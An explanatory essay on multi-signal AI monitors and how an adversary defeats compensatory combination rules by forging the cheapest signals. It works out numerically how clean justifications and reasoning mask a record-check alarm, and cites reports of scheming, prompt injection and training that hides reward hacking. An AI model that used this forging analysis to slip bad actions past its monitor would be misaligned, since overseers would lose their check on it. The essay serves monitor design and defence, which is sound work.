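# Multi-signal AI monitors and the forging of their cheapest signals

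## What a multi-signal monitor is and what it means to forge a signal

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. An AI monitor is a system, often a second language model, that checks those actions and decides whether to allow each one, block it, or send it to a person for review. A multi-signal monitor bases that decision on several measurements, called signals (or channels by some engineers). For a payment, the signals might be a check against the company's own list of suppliers, the explanation the agent attached, and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The formula that turns the signals into one verdict is the combination rule, also called an aggregation or fusion rule.

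Some signals are much easier to fake than others. For example, an agent that can't alter the supplier list can still write a reassuring explanation. Many combination rules let a good score on one signal offset a bad score on another, so an adversary who knows the rule may let the hardest signal to fake keep raising an alarm and improve the easier ones until the total looks safe. This problem existed before AI agents, in door locks that combine a face with a fingerprint, cars that combine cameras with radar, and filters that score software or loan applicants on many features.

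Companies use automatic monitors largely because people are bad at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very wide.

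One signal seldom catches everything. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that when a model in training cheated on coding tasks, a monitor with access to its written reasoning and its actions caught far more of the cheating than a monitor with access to its actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same point about reasoning models in general. Other kinds of checks also flag different cases. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares four verdicts on the same agent runs. A checker of explicit rules overlapped with the other three about as much as would be expected by chance. It flagged 95 runs that no other check flagged, while each of the others had only five to seven such runs. A learned alarm mostly repeated the outcome labels it was trained on. A flag from only one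 check can be a mistake, but a signal that only repeats another adds little.

### Thresholds, false alarms and likelihood ratios

A monitor usually computes a score for each action and compares it with a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of good actions it flags, and the miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version of its two-stage monitor. The first stage, a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in real traffic. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, which lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

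A monitor whose scores rank actions well can still miss bad actions when its false alarms are limited. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold together, under a limit on false alarms. Gao tested a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations, and its scores ranked a random bad case above a random good one about 92% of the time. With the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, the probe detected none of 38 bad cases, though Gao had set a minimum of 40 for a firm conclusion. A false alarm also becomes more likely over a long task. If each step of a harmless task has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, ten steps give about a 40% chance of at least one.

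To combine signals sensibly, one needs to know how much each reading is worth. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the probability of that reading if the action is bad, divided by its probability if the action is good. A reading with a ratio above 1 is incriminating: it raises the estimated probability that the action is bad. A reading with a ratio below 1 is reassuring. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. If the signals are independent, the odds after all the readings are

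odds before × ratio of signal A × ratio of signal B × ratio of signal C.

Two signals are independent here if, among bad actions, knowing the reading of one doesn't help predict the reading of the other, and the same is true among good actions.

The main combination rules are these:

- Sum of log likelihood ratios: add up the logarithms of the ratios, which amounts to multiplying the ratios, and flag the action if the total reaches a threshold.
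- Weighted average: average the signals' scores, with more weight on the signals that the designer trusts more.
- Maximum: take the most suspicious score and ignore the rest.
- All must pass: let the action through only if every signal reads clean.
- k of n: flag the action if at least k of the n signals raise an alarm.

The theory behind the first two comes from work on radar-like sensor networks. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, by Viswanathan and Varshney, reviews the basic result that likelihood ratio tests are optimal for sensors whose observations are independent in the sense just given. Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for cases where the centre receives only a yes or a no from each sensor. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* summarises that rule as a weighted average of the decisions, with weights that depend on each sensor's error rates. Designers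 of AI monitors have adopted the same family of rules. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, lists published designs that average scores, apply likelihood ratio tests or train a model to combine the signals. Zanolini also notes that requiring every check to pass is the safest policy but blocks the most good actions.

Sums and averages are compensatory rules, meaning that a reassuring reading can offset an incriminating one. This is useful when no reading has been forged. For example, a record check sometimes flags a harmless payment, and a sound explanation is a good reason to let the payment through. The maximum and the all-must-pass rule don't allow one reading to offset another.

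### Where forged readings come from

To forge a signal is to change its reading without changing the fact it should indicate. For example, a thief forges a signal by writing "refund approved by the customer" next to the transfer, but not by returning the money. The less an adversary must spend, risk or give up to change the reading, the easier the signal is to forge. Forgeries have at least three origins, which call for rather different precautions.

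An outsider can plant text. In Zanolini's example, an agent pays invoices, and an attacker forges an invoice e-mail that gives their own bank account instead of the supplier's. Any monitor that relies on the e-mail then finds that the payee matches the invoice. A fake security notice saying that the supplier is under investigation can also cause a monitor that relies on it to block a correct payment. This kind of text, which contains instructions for a model that was supposed to treat it only as data, is called prompt injection.

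A scheming model, which pursues hidden goals and tries to avoid being found out, can forge signals without outside help because it writes some of the evidence itself. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its monitor, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because it worries that the agent could talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also found that the monitor did worse on overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tools' output, so the agent's framing may do harm even when the agent isn't scheming. OpenAI warns that agents might similarly learn to reshape or obscure their written reasoning when they know that a monitor has access to it. The company found at the time that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, but its later tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decrease in how easy it was to monitor, as Gizmodo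 reported in September 2026.

Anthropic wrote of its coding monitor that it did not, at the time, see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months, and no real session reached the highest severity level, which covers coherent scheming. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but less than they seem, because a model that forged its signals well would produce the same results.

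The remaining source of forged signals is training, which can produce them without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning looks bad to a monitor. The model can recover the reward by behaving better, or by misbehaving with cleaner reasoning, and training favours whichever is easier. OpenAI tried this with its coding model. The model cheated somewhat less than before, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. (The monitor had access only to the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well a check on the code itself would work.) Google found something similar in a small training run outside its products, according to a passage of its Gemini 4 Argon safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of the model's reward hacks (its ways of gaming the grading) that went unmentioned in its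 reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Whether to call this forgery is partly a matter of taste, but it has the same effect on the monitor, which gives a reassuring reading while the misbehaviour continues.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are bad, and that a monitor sends an action to a human reviewer if the action's estimated probability of being bad is at least 10%. (A 1% rate is high. OpenAI's tens of millions of sessions produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests.) The monitor has three signals: A is a check of the action against a record the agent cannot write to, B is the agent's stated justification, and C is its written reasoning.

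| Signal and reading | Share of bad actions | Share of good actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarm | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| A: quiet | 10% | 99% | 0.10 |
| B: suspicious | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| B: clean | 20% | 95% | 0.21 |
| C: suspicious | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| C: clean | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

Signal A is the best of the three, and a signal like it is useful in practice because agents often announce success when the state of the system shows failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found such claims in 45–48% of the failed runs in some test settings, and found that language models acting as judges tended to rely on the confident closing words. B and C are also informative here, so a designer would be reluctant to drop them.

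The monitor multiplies the three ratios as if the signals were independent. (In practice B and C would hardly be, since the same agent writes both.) The odds start at 1 to 99, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so an action goes to review when the product of the ratios is at least 11. Three signals with two readings each give eight cases:

| A | B | C | Estimated probability of being bad | Share of bad actions | Share of good actions | Review? |
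|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | suspicious | suspicious | 99% | 64.8% | 0.005% | yes |
| alarm | clean | suspicious | 63% | 16.2% | 0.095% | yes |
| alarm | suspicious | clean | 62% | 7.2% | 0.045% | yes |
| quiet | suspicious | suspicious | 13% | 7.2% | 0.495% | yes |
| alarm | clean | clean | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.855% | no |
| quiet | clean | suspicious | 0.2% | 1.8% | 9.405% | no |
| quiet | suspicious | clean | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4.455% | no |
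| quiet | clean | clean | 0.002% | 0.2% | 84.645% | no |

In total, the monitor sends 95.4% of bad actions to review, with a false alarm rate of 0.64%. Signal A alone would catch 90%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The two weaker signals help the monitor catch some bad actions that A misses and clear most of the good actions that A flags by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 actions are bad, the reviewer receives about 95 bad actions and 63 good ones.

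Suppose B and C look clean on every bad action, but the adversary can't influence A. The result is the same whether a scheming model wrote both texts or training made them look clean. An alarm from A alone would put the probability at 48%, far above the threshold. But the clean justification divides the odds by 4.75 and the clean reasoning by 9, which lowers the estimate to 2.1%. When A raises no alarm, the estimate is even lower. The reviewer therefore sees none of these bad actions, even though A raises an alarm on nine out of ten of them. An adversary might not need to forge both texts, and would have reasons to prefer forging one over the other.

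So a company that used A alone would still have caught 90% of these actions, but with the two informative signals added it catches none. Its reviewer still receives about 63 of every 10,000 actions, all harmless, and has no obvious reason to think anything is wrong.

The estimate of 2.1% for an alarm with two clean readings is correct as long as nobody forges, because only 20% of bad actions then come with a clean justification and only 10% with clean reasoning. When an adversary forges both signals, every bad action comes with both, but the rule still divides the odds by 4.75 and by 9.

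## Which signals an adversary who knows the rule will forge

In the worked example, the adversary forged the agent's justification and its written reasoning but not the record. Whether that was its best choice depends on how much effort each forgery takes and how much it changes the total. Researchers in strategic classification study such choices. They look for classifiers that stay accurate when the subjects know the rule and expend effort to change their features (the field's word for signals).

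*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work builds on, and introduces it with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But once parents know that the number counts, they can fill an attic with unread books. This doesn't make their child any better at school, and the office loses a good predictor.

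### The designer moves first

The model is a game between two players. The designer publishes a rule f that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of readings. The subject starts with true readings x, sees the rule, and may present other readings x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The payoffs are

designer: the probability that f(x′) is the correct label for x

subject: f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The subject's best response is the x′ that makes its payoff as large as possible. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a subject that already passes changes nothing. A subject that fails looks for the cheapest set of readings that the rule accepts, and presents it if it costs less than 2. (The 2 is only a choice of units. For an adversary facing a monitor, it stands for whatever the adversary gains when a bad action goes through.)

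Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it and responds. The monitor in the worked example takes its likelihood ratios from actions on which nobody had forged anything. A designer who expects a response should instead predict the readings that subjects would present under each candidate rule, then pick the rule that is most accurate on the readings predicted for it.

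How hard it is to find that rule depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where each set of readings has a cost and the subject bears the difference between the new cost and the old one: c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. For example, a household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. The designer can then accept everyone whose presented readings have a cost above some threshold, and needs data only to set the threshold.

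If the cost function is also linear, this rule weights each feature in proportion to how hard it is to raise, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. The result depends on an assumption that seldom holds for forgery, which is that lowering one feature offsets the effort of raising another. Under that assumption, a subject can move with no net effort between all sets of readings that have the same total under the cost function, and no rule can separate them. But an agent that writes a worse explanation doesn't make the supplier list any easier to forge.

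Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even coming very close to the best rule is NP-hard, and that this holds even if the designer knows every subject's correct label. NP-hard means that an efficient method for this problem would also efficiently solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. If a subject can choose the least costly of k ways of cheating, each with separable costs, Hardt and colleagues' method still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

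*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is hard even to find a locally best rule, one that no small change improves. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) restricts the search to linear rules and shows that fitting one to data is efficient if all subjects face the same costs and those who deserve rejection want acceptance at least as much as everyone else does, but NP-hard if subjects' preferences can be arbitrary. These results don't matter for a monitor with three two-valued signals, which has eight possible sets of readings and so only 256 possible rules to check. With 20 such signals, there are about a million sets of readings and far too many rules to check them all.

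### Score change per unit of cost

The subject's problem is much easier than the designer's when the rule adds up a score. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, analyse a rule that accepts a subject if

g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + … ≥ g₀,

where the y's are the presented readings and the g's are their weights. Raising reading i by one point costs cᵢ, and the subject is willing to spend at most 1 in total. Each unit of money spent on reading i therefore adds gᵢ/cᵢ to the score. Hu and colleagues prove that the best response is to spend only on the reading with the highest ratio gᵢ/cᵢ, or on several if they tie, and only as much as it takes to reach the threshold. If the whole budget isn't enough, the subject changes nothing.

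Their proof works by swapping. Suppose the subject plans to spend an amount m on some reading j, although another reading k has a higher ratio. Move the amount m from j to k. The plan costs the same as before, but the score rises by

m × (gₖ/cₖ − gⱼ/cⱼ),

which is more than zero. The score is now above the threshold, so the subject can cut its spending a little and still pass. The original plan therefore wasn't the cheapest.

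The lemma doesn't cover readings with an upper limit, but the same swap works for them. As long as the reading with the highest ratio is below its limit, moving money to it improves the plan. So the subject spends on that reading until it reaches its limit, then on the reading with the next highest ratio, and so on, stopping at the threshold.

The easiest signal to forge therefore isn't always the target. Suppose a monitor also scores how tidy an agent's log messages are, and that tidying them takes 0.25 units of effort and lowers the suspicion score by 0.5. That is little effort, but it lowers the score by only 2 points per unit, so an adversary who can get 4 points per unit from another signal will start there. A signal that is hard to forge can also be the best target if the rule gives it enough weight.

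The result depends on linear costs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) also works out the best response for quadratic costs, where each further change to a reading adds more cost than the one before. The subject then changes every reading that has any weight, by an amount proportional to gᵢ/cᵢ, so even a signal with a very high cᵢ changes slightly. The better assumption probably varies by signal. An agent can add a few more reassuring words with almost no effort, however many it has already written, whereas each further change to a ledger may add to the risk that an accountant notices.

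### The worked example with costs

We assume for illustration that making a signal from the worked example read clean takes 1 unit of effort for the justification (B), 2 for the written reasoning (C) and 20 for the record check (A). In natural logarithms, the monitor's review threshold of 11 becomes a total score of 2.40. Forging a signal lowers the score by the difference between the logarithms of its two likelihood ratios, which for B is ln 16 − ln 0.21, or 4.33.

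| Signal | Fall in score if forged | Cost | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: justification | 4.33 | 1 | 4.33 |
| C: written reasoning | 4.39 | 2 | 2.20 |
| A: record check | 6.79 | 20 | 0.34 |

An action with three incriminating readings scores 9.47. The adversary has eight options:

| Signals forged | Score afterwards | Cost | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.47 | 0 | yes |
| B | 5.14 | 1 | yes |
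| C | 5.08 | 2 | yes |
| B and C | 0.74 | 3 | no |
| A | 2.68 | 20 | yes |
| A and B | −1.65 | 21 | no |
| A and C | −1.72 | 22 | no |
| all three | −6.05 | 23 | no |

Forging B and C takes 3 units of effort, by far the least of any way to get this action past the monitor. Forging A alone moves the score further than any other single forgery, but it takes 20 units and still fails. The adversary will leave A alone as long as forging it takes more than 2 units, the effort needed to forge C. A company that made its records ten times harder to forge would therefore gain nothing, because the adversary could still get this action past the monitor with 3 units of effort.

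The ratios are only a guide, since the adversary can't forge half a signal. If A took 3 units to forge, its ratio would be 2.26, slightly above C's. An adversary who followed the ratios would then forge B and A, which would take 4 units, although forging B and C would still be enough and would take only 3.

Many bad actions need less work than this one. For example, if the reasoning already reads clean, the adversary only has to forge the justification. Across all bad actions in the example, forging would take about 2.4 units per action on average. The share the monitor catches depends on how much a successful action is worth to the adversary. If it is worth less than 1 unit, forging is never worth the effort, and the monitor sends 95.4% of bad actions to review, as before. Between 2 and 3 units, forging isn't worth the effort for actions with three incriminating readings, so the monitor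 still catches those, which are 64.8% of all bad actions. Above 3 units, the monitor catches none.

### Unknown costs and imperfect responses

The adversary in this example knows the rule exactly, but it only needs to know that clean texts count in its favour, since two clean texts are always enough. Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust defence, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from the decisions.

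Not knowing the costs of forging is a more serious problem, mainly for the designer. Much of the theory assumes these costs are known. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, explicitly assume that both sides know the cost function's form and scale. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a designer who has to commit to one rule and has guessed the costs slightly wrong. They prove that for any two different cost functions in a broad class, there is a population on which a rule that is perfect under one may do no better than chance under the other.

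They construct that population to be as bad as possible, but they also find large losses in a more natural case, where accepted and rejected subjects form two bell-shaped clusters. Errors about the features that are easiest to change do the most harm there, because a subject's budget moves those features furthest. Suppose an adversary has a budget of 3 units. If the designer thinks that moving a signal by one point takes 0.2 units and it really takes 0.1, the adversary can move the signal by 30 points instead of 15. If the designer thinks it takes 20 units and it really takes 19.9, the difference is less than a thousandth of a point. So an overseer who can study these amounts closely for only a few signals should probably start with the signals that look easiest to forge.

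Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that a designer who assumes, as a precaution, that forging is easier than it is can still choose a bad rule. Some of the subjects who change their readings would otherwise be rejected by mistake, and a designer who overestimates how far they can change them sets the bar too high for these subjects. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose listing a range of plausible estimates of how hard forging is, then choosing the rule whose worst result over that range is best.

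An experiment by Hardt and colleagues is more hopeful. They took 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and assigned rough costs to changing each of 15 features. Removing a link, for example, loses a spammer income, while changing the number of words takes little effort. They then built their rule on deliberately distorted costs and calculated how spammers would respond under different, "true" costs. Their rule was still more accurate than a standard linear classifier, even when the spammers could change only a little. A mixture of the two often did better than either. These results don't contradict the theorems, which concern worst cases and particular populations. However, no real spammer took part, and the researchers also made up the "true" costs.

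*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies whether a designer can learn a good rule from experience without knowing how much each subject can manipulate its readings. The designer starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and finds out after each decision whether it was correct. In the easiest version, each subject can move its readings up to some distance in any direction, and the designer sees the true readings before choosing a rule. Each mistake eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so a list of 1,000 takes about ten mistakes. If the possible manipulations don't follow such a simple pattern, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the length of the list, even if the designer sees both the true and the manipulated readings.

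Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, are more optimistic. They assume that each subject can switch to at most k other sets of readings, and that the designer has a list of possible patterns of manipulation that includes the real one. Not knowing which pattern is real adds a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The timing of the designer's access to the true readings matters more, because manipulation multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly log k if the designer sees them before choosing a rule, and by roughly k if the designer sees them only afterwards.

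All these methods need the correct answer after every decision, which an overseer of AI agents may not have. If a bad action with well-forged signals goes through unnoticed, the overseer learns nothing from it or draws the wrong conclusion.

The remaining assumption is that subjects respond rationally, and people often don't. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked 100 people to advise a relative on a college application. The participants had ten hours to divide between a résumé and a cover letter, and in some versions also an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A chart correctly showed them how much each item counted. When the items had similar weights, 35 of 52 participants found the best split. When the weights were clearly unequal, only 6 of 48 did. Most of the others spent too little time on the most important item.

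*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rule designed for rational subjects can go wrong when its subjects aren't rational. People who fear losses may decide that manipulation isn't worth the effort, so the rule rejects honest subjects to prevent manipulation that would never have happened. The rule may also be too weak, because people who overrate their chances manipulate more than rational subjects would. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse with imperfectly rational subjects than with rational ones when many qualified applicants misjudge the rule and fall just short.

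Counting on such clumsiness in an adversary would be risky. The participants in the experiment had one attempt, in a survey that generally took five and a half minutes. An adversary who can try many versions and keep those that pass will get close to the best response without calculating it. Training that penalises suspicious-looking reasoning can produce the same result.

### What honest subjects pay

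When manipulation takes the same known effort for every subject, a designer can in principle undo it completely. Hu and colleagues do this by keeping the weights and raising the threshold by the most points a subject can gain with all the effort they are willing to make. Everyone who deserves acceptance can still reach the threshold, and nobody else can. But qualified subjects now have to make an effort too, and those who only just qualify have to make as much as they are willing to.

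If forging is harder for some subjects than for others, some honest subjects can't reach the threshold at all. Suppose a college wants students whose true score is at least 60. Rich applicants can buy up to 20 extra points with test preparation, and poor ones can buy up to 5. A threshold of 80 sorts the rich applicants perfectly but rejects poor ones with true scores from 60 to 74. A threshold of 65 sorts the poor applicants perfectly but admits rich ones with true scores from 45 to 59. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that when one rule has to serve both groups, any rule worth considering wrongly accepts only members of the group that can forge more easily and wrongly rejects only members of the other group.

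Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs of changing their readings can leave both groups worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' numerical examples, the designer starts with a threshold of about 0.40, which classifies everyone in the disadvantaged group correctly. The designer then offers to pay 44% of that group's costs. Because its members can now afford larger changes, the designer's best threshold rises to about 0.55, and some qualified members who passed before no longer do. Those who still pass pay more than they did without the subsidy. The other group is also worse off, and only the designer gains. Hu and colleagues also find cases in which everyone, including the designer, would prefer that nobody could change their readings.

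Accuracy alone doesn't measure this burden. Shen and colleagues point out that an earlier learning method, the strategic perceptron, makes a limited number of mistakes, but its subjects may keep manipulating their readings forever. They propose methods that, under certain assumptions, limit both the mistakes and the manipulation.

For an AI monitor, the honest subjects are harmless actions and the people who need them done. A payment to a new supplier may set off the record check because nobody has updated the list, and the agent may have no quick way to get it updated. In the worked example, an overseer could respond to forging by lowering the review threshold from 11 to 2. The monitor would then review every action that sets off the record check, however clean the two texts are. It would catch 90% of the bad actions again, even with both texts forged, but the number of harmless actions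 in review would rise from about 63 to about 148 in every 10,000. In the extra 85 cases, the record check was wrong and the agent had a clean explanation, which the monitor can no longer accept because a forged one would look the same. Unlike a qualified applicant, who can pay for a still better score, the agent cannot improve its own, because both of its texts already read as clean as they can.

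## What a reading is worth when it may have been forged

When an adversary forges justifications, more bad actions come with a clean justification than in testing. A clean justification should therefore lower the odds that an action is bad by less than the monitor assumes, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Lowering the review threshold to catch forgers changes how the overseer treats every action, even though the error is in the likelihood ratios of two signals.

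### The likelihood ratio with forging included

Let p be the share of bad actions that read clean on some signal when nobody forges it, and g the share of good actions that read clean. Let q be the probability that the adversary behind a bad action forges the signal so that it reads clean. A bad action can then read clean because the adversary forged the reading, which has probability q, or because the adversary left it alone and it read clean anyway, which has probability (1 − q)p. So

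P(clean given bad) = q + (1 − q)p

and the likelihood ratio of a clean reading is

(q + (1 − q)p) / g.

This ratio can never fall below q/g, however small p is, so beyond some point a company gains almost nothing by making its check more accurate on unforged justifications. Suppose it improves the check until only one bad action in 1,000 gets a clean reading in testing. Without forging, a clean justification would then divide the odds that an action is bad by 950. If the adversary forges 5% of the time, it divides them by slightly less than 19, and a check that made no mistakes in testing would still only divide them by 19.

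At q = 1 the ratio is 1/g, which is 1.05 for the justification and 1.11 for the written reasoning. A clean reading is then very weak evidence that the action is bad, because every bad action reads clean and a few good ones don't.

Forging also weakens the suspicious readings, because fewer bad actions produce them. It multiplies their ratio by 1 − q, so at q = 0.5 a suspicious justification multiplies the odds by 8 instead of 16. When q is above about 94%, the formula makes a suspicious justification count in the agent's favour, because a competent adversary would have cleaned it up. A rule that did this would encourage adversaries to write suspicious justifications, so it seems wise to stop the discount when the ratio reaches 1.

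*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version, for any number of signals and readings. For bad cases, the classifier considers every set of original readings that an adversary could have turned into the observed set. It multiplies how common each original set is among bad cases by the probability that the adversary would make that change, then adds up the results. Good cases keep their ordinary probabilities, because Naveiro and colleagues assume that only the adversary alters readings. With one signal and two possible readings, the sum for a clean reading is p, for the bad actions that read clean from the start, plus (1 − p)q, for the suspicious ones that the adversary cleaned up. This equals q + (1 − q)p. Some rules for biometric locks include a similar probability of spoofing.

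### An alarm with two clean texts

When the record check (A) raises an alarm but the justification (B) and the written reasoning (C) both read clean, the monitor in the worked example estimates a 2.1% chance that the action is bad. That estimate changes a great deal once forging is possible:

| What the adversary does | Bad actions with both texts clean | Likelihood ratio of two clean texts | Estimate after an alarm from A |
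|---|---|---|---|
| never forges | 2% | 0.02 | 2.1% |
| forges each text half the time, independently | 33% | 0.39 | 26% |
| forges both texts half the time, otherwise neither | 51% | 0.60 | 35% |
| always forges both | 100% | 1.17 | 52% |

The third row is higher than the second because an adversary who forges the texts independently often cleans up one and leaves the other suspicious. Joint forging is the more natural assumption whenever two signals share a source, and here the same agent writes both B and C.

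The monitor sends an action to review at odds of 1 to 9. The odds start at 1 to 99, and an alarm from A multiplies them by 90, which gives 10 to 11. For the final odds to reach 1 to 9, the likelihood ratio of the two clean texts has to be at least 11/90, or 0.122. Both texts read clean on 85.5% of good actions, so they must read clean on at least 0.122 × 85.5%, or 10.45%, of bad ones. With joint forging, this means

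q + (1 − q) × 0.02 ≥ 0.1045,

which holds when q is at least 8.6%. An overseer who thinks there is even a one in ten chance that the adversary forges both texts should therefore review the action. If the adversary forges the texts independently, the chance has to be about 21% for each.

With joint forging at q = 0.5, the adjusted monitor reviews exactly the actions on which A raises an alarm. It no longer reviews actions with two suspicious texts but no alarm from the record check, because the estimate for that case falls from 13% to 7%. It catches 90% of bad actions whether or not anyone forges, and sends 99 harmless actions in every 10,000 to review. Lowering the threshold to 2 also caught 90% of forgers' actions, but sent 148 harmless ones to review.

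The 8.6% figure depends heavily on how common bad actions are. If 2% of actions are bad, review is warranted once the chance of joint forging exceeds about 3%. If 0.5% are bad, the threshold rises to 19%. If only 0.1% are bad, no chance of forging is high enough to warrant review, because an alarm from A alone puts the estimated chance of a bad action at only about 8%. The operator then needs a more accurate record check or has to accept reviewing actions that are probably harmless.

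### Why the discount grows with the stakes

An adversary forges a signal when

(rise in the chance of getting through) × (value of getting through) > cost to forge.

So q isn't a fixed property of the signal, as p and g roughly are. It also depends on what the adversary stands to gain. The earlier assumption was that forging takes 1 unit of effort for the justification and 2 for the reasoning. Suppose the adversary knows the original rule and all three readings, and forges only what it must. When A raises an alarm, two clean texts then mean the following:

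| Value of success to the adversary | Bad actions with both texts clean | Estimate after an alarm from A |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 unit | 2% | 2.1% |
| 1 to 2 units | 10% | 9.6% |
| 2 to 3 units | 28% | 23% |
| above 3 units | 100% | 52% |

In the second row, the adversary forges the justification when the reasoning already looks clean. In the third row, it also forges the reasoning when the justification already looks clean, and in the last row it forges both if necessary. So the same two texts are good evidence about a small refund but almost no evidence about a large transfer. A monitor that gives a clean justification the same likelihood ratio for every action will be wrong about at least one of these two actions.

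The value of q also depends on the rule. If the overseer stops giving credit for clean texts on large transfers, the adversary gains nothing by forging them and may stop, which would make clean texts informative again. A low rate of forging under a strict rule is therefore a poor reason to relax the rule. Naveiro and colleagues encounter the same circularity in their model, where the classifier has to estimate what the adversary believes about the classifier. They suggest modeling only as many levels of belief as the available information supports, and using a deliberately vague guess at the last level.

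### Costly signals and costly lies

Economists have studied the link between cost and credibility for half a century. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyses why an employer might treat education as evidence of ability. In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education adds nothing to either figure, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less able workers don't bother if

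2 − y* < 1,

and the more able ones do if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell from education which group each person belongs to. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. So a signal that people can alter is informative only if it costs less for those who have the quality it is meant to indicate. Spence calls an attribute that people can't alter an index, and a record that the agent cannot write to is an index in this sense.

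Whether the education requirement separates the groups also depends on the stakes, which in the example are a difference in pay of 1. If the difference were G, the requirement y* would have to lie between G and 2G to separate the groups. A requirement of 1.5 units therefore works when the difference in pay is between 0.75 and 1.5. At a difference of 5, everyone gets the education and the employer can no longer tell the groups apart.

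Written applications seem to have gone through something like this when language models made them easy to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with each bid. Before language models were widespread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better tailored ones had taken less effort on average.

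Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool's launch. The fall appeared in the first month and was larger among employers with recent hiring experience. It also affected letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell them apart from letters written with it. The correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%, so employers seem to have relied more on these scores, which are harder to fake. In effect, employers had raised their estimate of q without having a measurement of it.

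How much harm this did is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated the market with no written signal. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool's launch, though they call this result preliminary. The two findings are compatible, because the market Cui and colleagues studied still had part of the signal that the simulation removed.

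An agent's justification can still be evidence, even though a false one takes no more effort to write than a true one. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that signals can stay honest without burdening honest senders, as long as lying does enough harm to the liar. Biologists had widely held that an honest signal between animals with conflicting interests must itself be a burden, like a peacock's tail. In the paper's simplest model, an animal of quality q (here a measure of fitness, not a probability) can signal any level up to q without harm, but signalling a higher level is fatal. Every animal then signals its true quality and suffers no harm from doing so.

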